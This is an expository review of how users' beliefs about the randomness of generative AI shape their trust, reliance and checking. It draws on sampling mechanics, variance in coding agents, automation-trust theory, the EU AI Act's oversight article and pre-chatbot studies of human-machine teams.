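# How users' mental models of stochastic AI shape their ability to oversee it

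## Mental models, oversight and the sources of randomness in generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other material in response to a request. Most are stochastic, or nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs. Ordinary software seldom behaves this way. The outputs of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, vary partly by design and partly as a side effect of how companies run the models. People who check a chatbot's work therefore have to decide whether a changed answer is a harmless rewording or a sign of trouble, and their decision depends on why they think the answer changed.

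### Mental models and oversight

Psychologists call an idea of this kind a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* describe it as a person's internal representation of a system, built through use and shaped by prior knowledge and expectations. People use it to predict what the system will do and to choose their own next step. A crude mental model can still be useful, but it does harm when it leads to a wrong prediction at a point that matters. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from programming. Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, skips any file listed in a file named .gitignore. A programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent also skips those files may let it send sensitive data to an outside company.

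Oversight means checking a system's outputs or actions and then accepting, correcting, rerunning or stopping them. For example, a home cook might ask a chatbot to rewrite a cake recipe for ten people instead of four. The original uses 200 g of flour, so the new one should use 500 g. The cook oversees the chatbot when she multiplies 200 by 2.5 herself to check the amount, or when she asks again and compares the two recipes.

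Trust is an attitude, while reliance is an act. The cook trusts the chatbot if she expects it to get quantities right, and she relies on it when she weighs out the amount on the screen. With guests due in an hour, she may rely on a recipe she does not trust. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, for example weighing out an incorrect 400 g because the recipe reads well. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output or avoiding a system that would help. The cook underrelies if she discards two correct recipes because their wording differs. A questionnaire about trust cannot detect either mistake, since both depend on whether the output was right.

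### How sampling works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for managers and researchers, go through the steps. The model takes in all the text so far, including the request, any hidden instructions and the part of the answer that already exists. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

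pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the system's operator sets. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) has a convenient example, the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose that only two words are in contention, "eggs" with a score of 2 and "butter" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the formula gives "eggs" a weight of exp(2), about 7.39, and "butter" a weight of exp(1), about 2.72. The probability of "eggs" is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Other temperatures change the odds:

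| Temperature | "eggs" (score 2) | "butter" (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

The next step, sampling, is random. The software draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.73 selects "eggs" and anything higher selects "butter". The software adds the selected word to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of top tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

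Variation adds up quickly over successive choices. If a text contained ten choices with odds of 73 to 27, two runs would agree on all ten less than 1% of the time. Other texts hardly vary at all. If the favourite led by 10 points instead of 1, it would win 99.995% of draws at T = 1. This is why, as Banks notes in *AI Will Never Give the Same Answer Twice* (2026), a question about the world's tallest mountain returns Everest every time, while a request for a draft returns something new. Banks also points out that ChatGPT and Claude do not show users the temperature control, so users cannot tell from the interface that it exists. Image generators vary instead because they start each picture from random noise.

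Temperature changes how often the most probable token is drawn, but not which token is most probable. The software draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value, the seed. With the same seed, model, input and arithmetic, sampling produces identical text, so Hydari and Iqbal stress that "stochastic" does not mean "unrepeatable". Under controlled conditions the network's calculation is also fixed, and chance enters when the software draws a token. They therefore reject the idea that the network moves randomly through lines of reasoning.

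### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Setting T to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and always picks the top-scoring token. In theory this removes all randomness, and until recently many specialists assumed that it did so in practice. In *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) ran most of their GPT-3.5 tests at temperature zero, assuming that each query would then have one fixed response.

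The best-known counterexample comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

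The cause begins with rounding. Computers store each number with a limited count of digits, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In a format that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1230. Adding the two 4s together first gives a total of 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied and a discrepancy changes which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

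Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics contest with only 30 problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. The variation almost vanished when the researchers stored numbers with more digits.

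Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions changes between identical requests because of how the chip schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. They attribute the change to batching, in which providers process many users' requests together to make better use of the hardware. The number of other people using the service at that moment determines the size of the batch, which in turn determines how the software splits up its sums. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits this account too, since batch size was among the things they varied. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers matched.

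Besides batching, answers to the same request can vary because the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request with the same opening text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports experiments in which each request was sent alone, so that no other user's request could interfere. Answers could still change when the server reused calculations, but they repeated token for token once that reuse was switched off.

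Companies could remove most of this variation, but their systems would run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one request for a repeatable answer cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns are why providers mostly keep the technique for debugging and verification. The slowdown may be shrinking, as *Detent* (November 2026) describes a system that fixes the choice of routines before any request arrives and runs at close to normal speed. Even with such a system, a chatbot that samples at T = 1 would still give varying answers.

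### Changes that are not sampling

The cook types the same sentence on Monday and Friday, but Friday's recipe has no eggs. Random sampling is only one possible reason. The chatbot may have a memory feature that stored a remark the cook made on Wednesday about an allergy. A web search may have returned a different baking site. The company may have rewritten the hidden instructions it adds to the start of every conversation, or replaced the model with a newer version.

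Hydari and Iqbal sort such causes by the layer of the system where they enter. Memory, retrieved documents and hidden instructions change the text that the model receives, so two requests that look identical on screen can be different inputs. Updates to web pages and databases change search results. A new model version changes the calculation itself. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed prevents none of these changes. Rerunning the request for an afternoon will not reveal them all either, because answers that agree on Monday may differ from Friday's after a model update.

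Variation matters more in an agent, a system that uses a language model to plan and take actions such as running code, querying a database or placing an order. A different token in a chat may change a phrase, but in an agent it may change an action, whose result then feeds into every later step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few characters but return different sets of customers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated runs of programming agents and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different strategies.

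### How much current systems vary

Programming agents supply the best measurements, because automated tests can decide whether each attempt worked. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, ran an agent twice on real repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a standard test set, with three different models at temperature zero. Between 80% and 88% of the tasks kept the same outcome, so 12% to 20% flipped between success and failure. Their success rates also allow a count of what the stable tasks looked like:

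| Model | Same outcome twice | Solved both times | Failed both times | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 44 tasks | 178 tasks | 16% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80% | 19 tasks | 194 tasks | 20% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 88% | 124 tasks | 110 tasks | 12% |

For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stable outcome was usually a stable failure.

*WatchPoint* (September 2026), a study of web-development tasks, found similar rates at temperature zero: with the model M2.7, 11.5% of 980 tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other, and with GLM-5, 12.7% of 820 did. Two runs understate the number of tasks that can both succeed and fail, since a task that succeeds half the time will give the same result twice in half of all pairs of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 500 tasks ten times. Devstral-2, the strongest model they tested, solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average run. They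 estimate that it would solve 76.2% at least once in five attempts and 49.1% on all five. A user who ran the agent five times would therefore see both success and failure on about 27% of the tasks.

Newer models may be steadier, though the evidence is thin. *EvoWeb* (October 2026) repeated a whole web-programming test three times with several closed models. The overall grade of Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.004, against about 0.025 for the older Sonnet 4.6 and for Opus 4.8. The gaps between tiers of models were 0.05 or more. However, an overall grade can stay stable while results on individual tasks change between runs, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 of 512 in the next, yet 35 of the 128 tasks succeeded on some of the eight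 runs and failed on others. A person overseeing an agent usually has one task in front of her, so the relevant figure for her is how often the result on a single task changes between runs.

All these figures measure success or failure on programming tasks. The wording of answers varies far more, as the Feynman test showed, so the 12% and 20% figures can't be assumed to hold for recipes.

### Variation and error

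Whether an output varies is one question and whether it is wrong is another, and users often merge them. Each combination of answers is possible:

| | Every answer is right | Some or all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output varies between runs** | Varied and right: the recipes differ in wording and order, and all of them call for 500 g of flour. | Varied and sometimes wrong: most of the recipes call for 500 g, a few for 400 g. |
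| **Output is stable** | Stable and right: every recipe calls for 500 g, in the same words. | Stable and wrong: every recipe multiplies the baking time by 2.5 as well, and the cake burns. |

In most writing tasks, it is normal for correct responses to differ. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that the same query may produce different and equally acceptable responses, which makes it hard to write a test that allows for legitimate variety and still catches real failures. Sometimes responses vary because the request is ambiguous. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the cargo space of a car without stating whether the rear seats were up or down, and repeated sampling often produced two clusters of answers, either of which could be correct depending on what the person meant.

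Users can easily miss errors when an AI is consistently wrong, because nothing on the screen reveals them. The small agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* failed 83 of its 128 tasks on all eight runs and solved 10 on all eight. The tests recorded only success or failure, so the agent may have failed the same task in a different way on each run. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which ran coding agents five times on improvements to existing software, likewise warns that low variance can reflect consistently limited performance.

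Measures of consistency also fail, by construction, to distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages over tasks. An agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1. The measure does separate some agents with equal accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of attempts. If one solves three tasks out of four every time and never solves the fourth, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 75% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.25. An overseer can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but she has to check every piece of work from the second.

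Turning down the randomness therefore does not make a system more accurate. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong amount of flour, "400", a score of 2 and the right amount, "500", a score of 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the share of wrong recipes from 73% to 88%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of real tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Its overall score varied about as much from run to run at zero as at 1. Changing the temperature made no detectable difference for Devstral-2.

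The cook's second request to the chatbot is therefore a partial check. If one answer gives 400 g of flour and the other 500 g, she can spot the error, although she still has to work out which amount is right. She can't check the baking time this way, because it is the same in both answers. The more often the system repeats its mistakes, the less two matching answers should reassure her. To catch a repeated mistake, she needs to check outside the system, for example by consulting a cookbook or looking into the oven.

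## What theory says an overseer needs to know about errors

A cook can use a cookbook to catch a mistake that the chatbot would repeat on every run, but this takes time, and if she looked up every line she would have little reason to ask a chatbot. She has to choose which answers to check. For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists and engineers studied how people who supervised autopilots, alarms and factory controllers made that choice. Their work describes what an overseer should believe about a machine's errors, and simple arithmetic shows what happens when she believes something else.

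### Matching trust to the machine

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation (overreliance) from disuse (underreliance). *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to language models.

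Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and say they often result from designers ignoring the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99% of the hours when a pump is failing and in 1% of the hours when it is fine. If the pump fails in one hour out of 1,000, only about 9% of the alarms are real, and the operators will learn to ignore them. A cook who treats every change in a chatbot's answer as a warning has the same problem. The wording of nearly every recipe changes, but few recipes contain a wrong amount, so she will either throw away good recipes or stop noticing changes, including the one from 500 g to 400 g.

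Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. A cook who expects 98% of a chatbot's recipes to be right when only 95% are trusts it too much. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust differs between levels of capability. It is poor if the cook trusts a chatbot that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. She might trust the chatbot to scale up the flour in a recipe but not to adjust the baking time (functional specificity), and she might reconsider after the company replaces the model (temporal specificity). Functional specificity comes close to what AI researchers call knowing the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets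 wrong.

Both accounts allow for unreliable machines, but the unreliability they describe differs from that of sampling. Parasuraman and Riley's argument about alarms assumes that detection and false-alarm rates hold steady long enough for a designer to set a threshold. They also list consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports flight-simulation experiments in which people were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between low and high every ten minutes. Those experiments varied the failure rate. A chatbot that errs in 5% of runs every week has a constant failure rate even though its wording keeps changing, so the finding doesn't show that varied wording keeps people alert.

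Lee and See allow a machine's capability to change over time, and they distinguish chronic failures, such as a software bug, from acute ones, after which the machine returns to its earlier capability. A chatbot that gives the wrong amount of flour once in 20 runs when scaling a recipe fits neither description well. The error usually disappears on the next run, as an acute failure would, but the 5% risk remains. An overseer who regards the failure as acute will think the problem is over, while one who regards it as chronic may conclude that the chatbot can't scale recipes.

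### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong recipe costs the cook 200 minutes, for another trip to the shop and a second cake. Comparing the recipe with a cookbook takes 6 minutes and catches every error. She should check when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of the check. Here the break-even point is 6 / 200, or 3%. If 5% of recipes are wrong, skipping the check costs her 10 minutes on average, so the check is worth it. If she believes that only 2% are wrong, she expects to lose 4 minutes and skips it. Her mistaken belief then costs her an average of 4 minutes per recipe, the difference between the 10 she loses and the 6 she could have spent.

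Many other mistakes about the rate would do no harm. She could believe that 10% or even 40% of recipes are wrong and still make the right decision, because those figures are above 3%, as is the true rate of 5%. An error in her belief matters only if it crosses the break-even point, which depends on the stakes. If a failed cake wasted only 60 minutes, the break-even point would be 10%, and she would be right to skip the check at a true error rate of 5%.

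Under this rule, it is acceptable to leave some errors uncaught. Lee and See cite Neville Moray's work on operators whose monitoring may look careless but balances the effort of checking against the probability of a failure. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's review of about 50 papers, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), likewise recommends judging reliance by how often the system can be expected to be right, rather than by the outcome of one case. It quotes an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person makes a good decision by following the AI, even in the rare case when it turns out to be wrong.

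An average error rate is still a crude guide to what needs checking. Suppose a third of the cook's requests involve new baking times, where the chatbot errs 13% of the time, and the rest only need multiplication, where it errs 1% of the time. The average is 5%. Checking every recipe takes 6 minutes per request, while checking none makes her lose an average of 10 minutes per request to errors. If she checks only the recipes with new baking times, the average falls to about 3.3 minutes, with 2 spent on checks and 1.3 lost to errors in the other recipes. Knowing where the errors fall saves her nearly half the time she would spend checking everything.

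She also needs to know which errors a check can catch. If it catches only a share d of them, it is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. Asking the chatbot again might take one minute and expose the 30% of errors that differ between runs. At a 5% error rate, this saves an average of 3 minutes, more than the minute it takes. But 3.5% of recipes would still contain an error that the second answer repeats, which is above the 3% at which checking the cookbook becomes worthwhile. A cook who thinks all errors are random will expect the second answer to expose nearly all of them and will not check the cookbook.

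### What a person learns from one run

All of this depends on p, which no chatbot displays. Lee and See distinguish performance, which is what a person sees a machine do, from process, which is what she knows about how it works. She can estimate p by watching performance, but her beliefs about process determine how much she learns from each run.

Users who think a chatbot is deterministic will treat one correct answer as proof that the same request will always get a correct answer, which makes a second check seem unnecessary. If each run actually has a 5% chance of error, 95% of these users will see a correct first answer and stop checking.

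Someone who thinks of runs as random draws learns much more slowly. Let q be the unknown probability that a run succeeds, and suppose that she begins with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n successes in n runs, the probability that the next run succeeds is the probability of n + 1 successes in a row divided by the probability of n in a row:

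∫₀¹ qⁿ⁺¹ dq / ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After one success she expects another with probability 2/3, and after ten with probability 11/12. Her estimate of the error rate, 1 / (n + 2), falls below the 3% break-even point only after 32 clean runs. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5% has an 81% chance of failing at least once in 32 runs, so she will probably discover the problem before she stops checking. The user who thinks the chatbot is deterministic checks one run and stops if it is correct, so he has a 5% chance of discovering the problem.

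Ruling out a given error rate takes longer still. If 5% of runs fail, ten clean runs in a row happen 60% of the time, so such a streak is weak evidence that the error rate is lower than 5%. To rule out a 5% error rate at 95% confidence, she needs a clean streak that a system with that rate would produce less than 5% of the time. That takes 59 runs, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ < 0.05. To rule out 3%, the rate that matters for her decision, she needs 99. She has to check each run to know that it is clean, and 99 checks of 6 minutes take almost ten hours. That is too long to spend on one recipe, so in practice people pool their experience of many different requests, which helps only if the errors on those requests are alike.

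Belief in determinism also leads to the opposite mistake. If the first recipe is wrong, the cook concludes that the chatbot will always get this request wrong and puts the chance of success at zero. With a uniform prior, she would put it at 1/3 after a single failure, and at 20/22, or 91%, after 19 successes and one failure. A strict believer in determinism can explain a failure that follows a success on the same request only by supposing that someone has changed or broken the system.

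The two beliefs also lead to different next steps. A person who thinks of runs as random may simply send the request again. If the system succeeds on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, two tries give her a 94% chance of at least one success. Someone who thinks the system is deterministic sees no point in repeating the request, so she rewrites it. Even if the new wording makes no difference, it will succeed 75% of the time, and when it does, she will credit the rewrite. She may then keep using a useless trick in all her later requests.

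Too little trust and too much trust are both hard to correct. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. A cook who gives up on an AI after one bad recipe, for example, never sees its good ones. When trust is high, people monitor less, and their trust may keep growing even if faults occur now and then. A cook who has stopped checking the AI's recipes may blame her oven when one fails.

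### Errors that are not independent

The calculation with the uniform prior assumes that each run on a given request is an independent draw with the same chance of success. Real errors often don't fit this assumption. If a chatbot always fails on the same 5% of requests and never on the rest, the believer in determinism is right that one check per request is enough until the system changes, and 59 clean runs reveal no more than one. If its errors fall at random, every new output is equally likely to be wrong. An overseer who knows only that 5% of recipes are wrong can't tell whether to check each request once or check every output.

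Current systems appear to lie between these extremes. In the paired runs of programming agents by Liu and colleagues, most tasks kept their outcome but some flipped. If those flips went equally often in each direction, the published counts imply how well one run predicted the next:

| | Another success after a success | Another failure after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in determinism | 100% | 100% |
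| Uniform prior | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 89% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 42% | 88% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 89% | 87% |

With all three models, one failure on these tasks was a fairly good sign of another, so giving up after one bad run was more reasonable than the uniform prior suggests. Treating one success as proof was less reasonable, especially with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which failed more than half the time after succeeding once. The figures pool hard and easy tasks and come from software repair, so they don't give the odds for recipes. They do show that a person can also attribute too much to chance, because someone who puts every failure down to bad luck will keep rerunning a task that the system almost never solves.

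### People who do not calculate

People seldom work out these numbers. Lee and See note that even experts rarely make conscious calculations when they decide, and that trust also comes from feeling and from analogy, such as a system's reputation or the category a person puts it in. Passi and colleagues report that users often take an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people who are short of time and attention may accept an output without properly verifying it. The checking rule is therefore more useful as a standard for judging decisions than as a description of how people make them.

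Emotional reactions to errors can also be a poor guide to the expected loss. Lee and See cite studies in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. A chatbot's random slips might then reduce trust more than its consistent errors do, even if the consistent errors do more harm. But the comparison is limited, because the operators could work around the constant fault only once they knew about it, and the cook doesn't know that every recipe gives the wrong baking time.

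Better beliefs also wouldn't prevent every bad decision. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes people who don't realise they have an alternative, people who misjudge how well each option would serve them, and people who knowingly choose the worse option. Learning the true error rate helps with misjudgement, but it does little for a cook who knows she should check and doesn't make the effort.

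Behaviour alone is weak evidence of a user's mental model. Lee and See report that people who expect perfect automation may abandon it when they find a flaw. A belief that the system is deterministic could lead them to do this, but so could disappointment. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask people what they expect from a second run, or offer them one and see whether they take it.

### What European law asks of overseers

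The European Union has written some of these ideas into law. *Article 14* of its AI Act covers the oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Finally, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

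Article 14 does not mention that the same input can produce different outputs. Overseers arguably must understand this because it is a relevant limitation of any generative system, but a provider could also describe average accuracy in detail without saying whether errors recur. The article warns of overreliance but not underreliance. Under the checking rule, a warning that raises the cook's estimate of the error rate from 2% to 5% helps her if the true rate is 5%. If the true rate is 1%, the warning makes her spend 6 minutes checking to save an average of 2.

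*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, raises further doubts about the awareness duty. It argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also finds the duty hard to enforce.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.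 The July regulation also loosened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

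## Experiments with error-prone automation before chatbots

The European rules are based on the idea that overseers can learn a system's limitations if the provider explains them. Researchers tested parts of this idea in the decade before chatbots became common, using simpler systems such as music recommenders and forecasting formulas. Most of these systems gave short answers that were easy to score, so researchers could compare what people believed about a system with what it did.

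### Learning where a machine fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. They treat a user's mental model as the set of inputs on which she trusts the system. Where that set differs from the inputs the AI gets right, she will accept a wrong output or reject a right one.

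An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. Suppose a hospital program predicts which patients will need to return to the hospital. If it errs only for older patients with high blood pressure, one combination of features describes its errors. If it also errs for younger patients with low blood pressure, the rule needs two combinations, so the boundary is less parsimonious.

A boundary is stochastic if the rule doesn't cleanly separate wrong outputs from right ones. For example, the boundary is non-stochastic if the program errs for every young patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else. It becomes more stochastic if the program gets 10% of those patients right.

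A deterministic program can have a stochastic error boundary. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons: the program may trade accuracy on some unusual cases for simpler rules, it may use information that the doctor can't see, or the outcome may depend on things that nobody recorded. Sampling adds a fourth, because a chatbot can get the same recipe right on one run and wrong on the next.

In the experiment, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept it or press a "compute" button that found the right answer but earned them nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and they saw the result after every choice. The researchers generated the definition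 of "defective" at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

One worker's record shows how this learning went. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to reject small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones separately, made another mistake on a red one, and rejected all small circles only after about 45 rounds. Across the experiment, workers earned more when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two did, and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

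To study stochasticity, the researchers varied how reliably the rule predicted errors. If Marvin errs with probability e, accepting its answer earns an average of 4(1 − e) − 16e = 4 − 20e cents, so it pays to accept when e is below 20%. The conditions work out as follows:

| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting, objects that fit | Average gain from accepting, other objects | Share of workers choosing correctly |
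|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

In every condition, the best policy was to reject Marvin's judgments on objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. Workers found this policy even when Marvin was right on 30% of those objects, but they failed to find it when Marvin also made occasional errors on the other objects. By analogy, a cook could learn to distrust a chatbot's baking times even if some were right, as long as its flour amounts were always right. Occasional errors in the flour amounts would make the pattern much harder to see.

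The size of the effect is uncertain. In the last condition, even a worker who followed the best policy would have been wrong in 15% of rounds, so 85% is a fairer ceiling for accuracy than 100%. Workers in that condition also had less to gain from learning the rule, because accepting a safe-looking object earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. For this comparison, they reported the share of correct choices but not the money earned, so the effect on the team's score is unknown.

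Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes accept a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are more predictable. They also cite their earlier finding that a more accurate update can make a team perform worse if the new version errs on inputs where users had learned to trust the old one. As a shortcut, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test the system and tell users how well it does on particular groups of cases. Few researchers have followed up on the comparison between kinds of error, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes little prior work on it.

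### Teaching people how a recommender works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested the value of teaching people how a machine works, rather than when it fails. The study used an internet radio service called AuPair. Users started a station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs or adding instructions, such as a preference for garage rock. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how the program chose songs, including how it determined which artists were similar.

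The researchers then asked participants six multiple-choice questions about how to get a particular result from AuPair, and repeated the questions after five days of use. The group with the longer lesson did better both times. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so using the radio taught people little about how it worked. Yet the group with the shorter lesson grew more confident in its understanding, with its average self-rating rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the longer-lesson group's 5.3.

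The evidence that understanding gave people better control is weak. Only the listener can judge a personal playlist, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the radio had been worth the effort. The longer lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied, and their scores on the six questions did not predict either answer. People whose scores improved over the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, but this improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also be reversed, since people who enjoy adjusting a radio may learn more about it.

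A year later, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the explanations themselves. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, they gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper sheets explaining the choices. The sheets differed in whether they described the program's real method or a simplified one, and in how much of the system they covered. Three of the four people with the best mental models had sheets that were both accurate and complete. The people with the most simplified sheets trusted them least. With only four or five people per group, these patterns are suggestive at best.

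One of the sheets came close to explaining a stochastic system. The program had built 100 decision trees, each from a random selection of songs, and let them vote. The sheet showed listeners the result, for example that the program had predicted they would like a song in 93 of 100 attempts. Versions of this certainty score appeared in three of the four groups, but only two participants ever mentioned it, once each. They had little reason to care, since a bad recommendation meant only a few minutes of dull music. All 17 participants also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one sheet listed everything the program used.

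*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that people need to know how a system behaves as well as understand the technology behind it. A cook could understand the softmax formula, for example, and still not know that her chatbot often gets baking times wrong. In the paper's study, people who won more often at a word-guessing game with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately, although winning may have taught them what it could do.

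### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

Even accurate feedback about a machine can lead people to a worse decision. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, people used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same data. The model was a fixed formula, so it always gave the same forecast for the same applicant.

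In four of the studies, the researchers divided participants into groups before the paid forecasts began. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, another made their own forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one study were someone else's.

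The model was more accurate in every study, with human errors 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four studies, this was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency to prefer inferior human forecasts.

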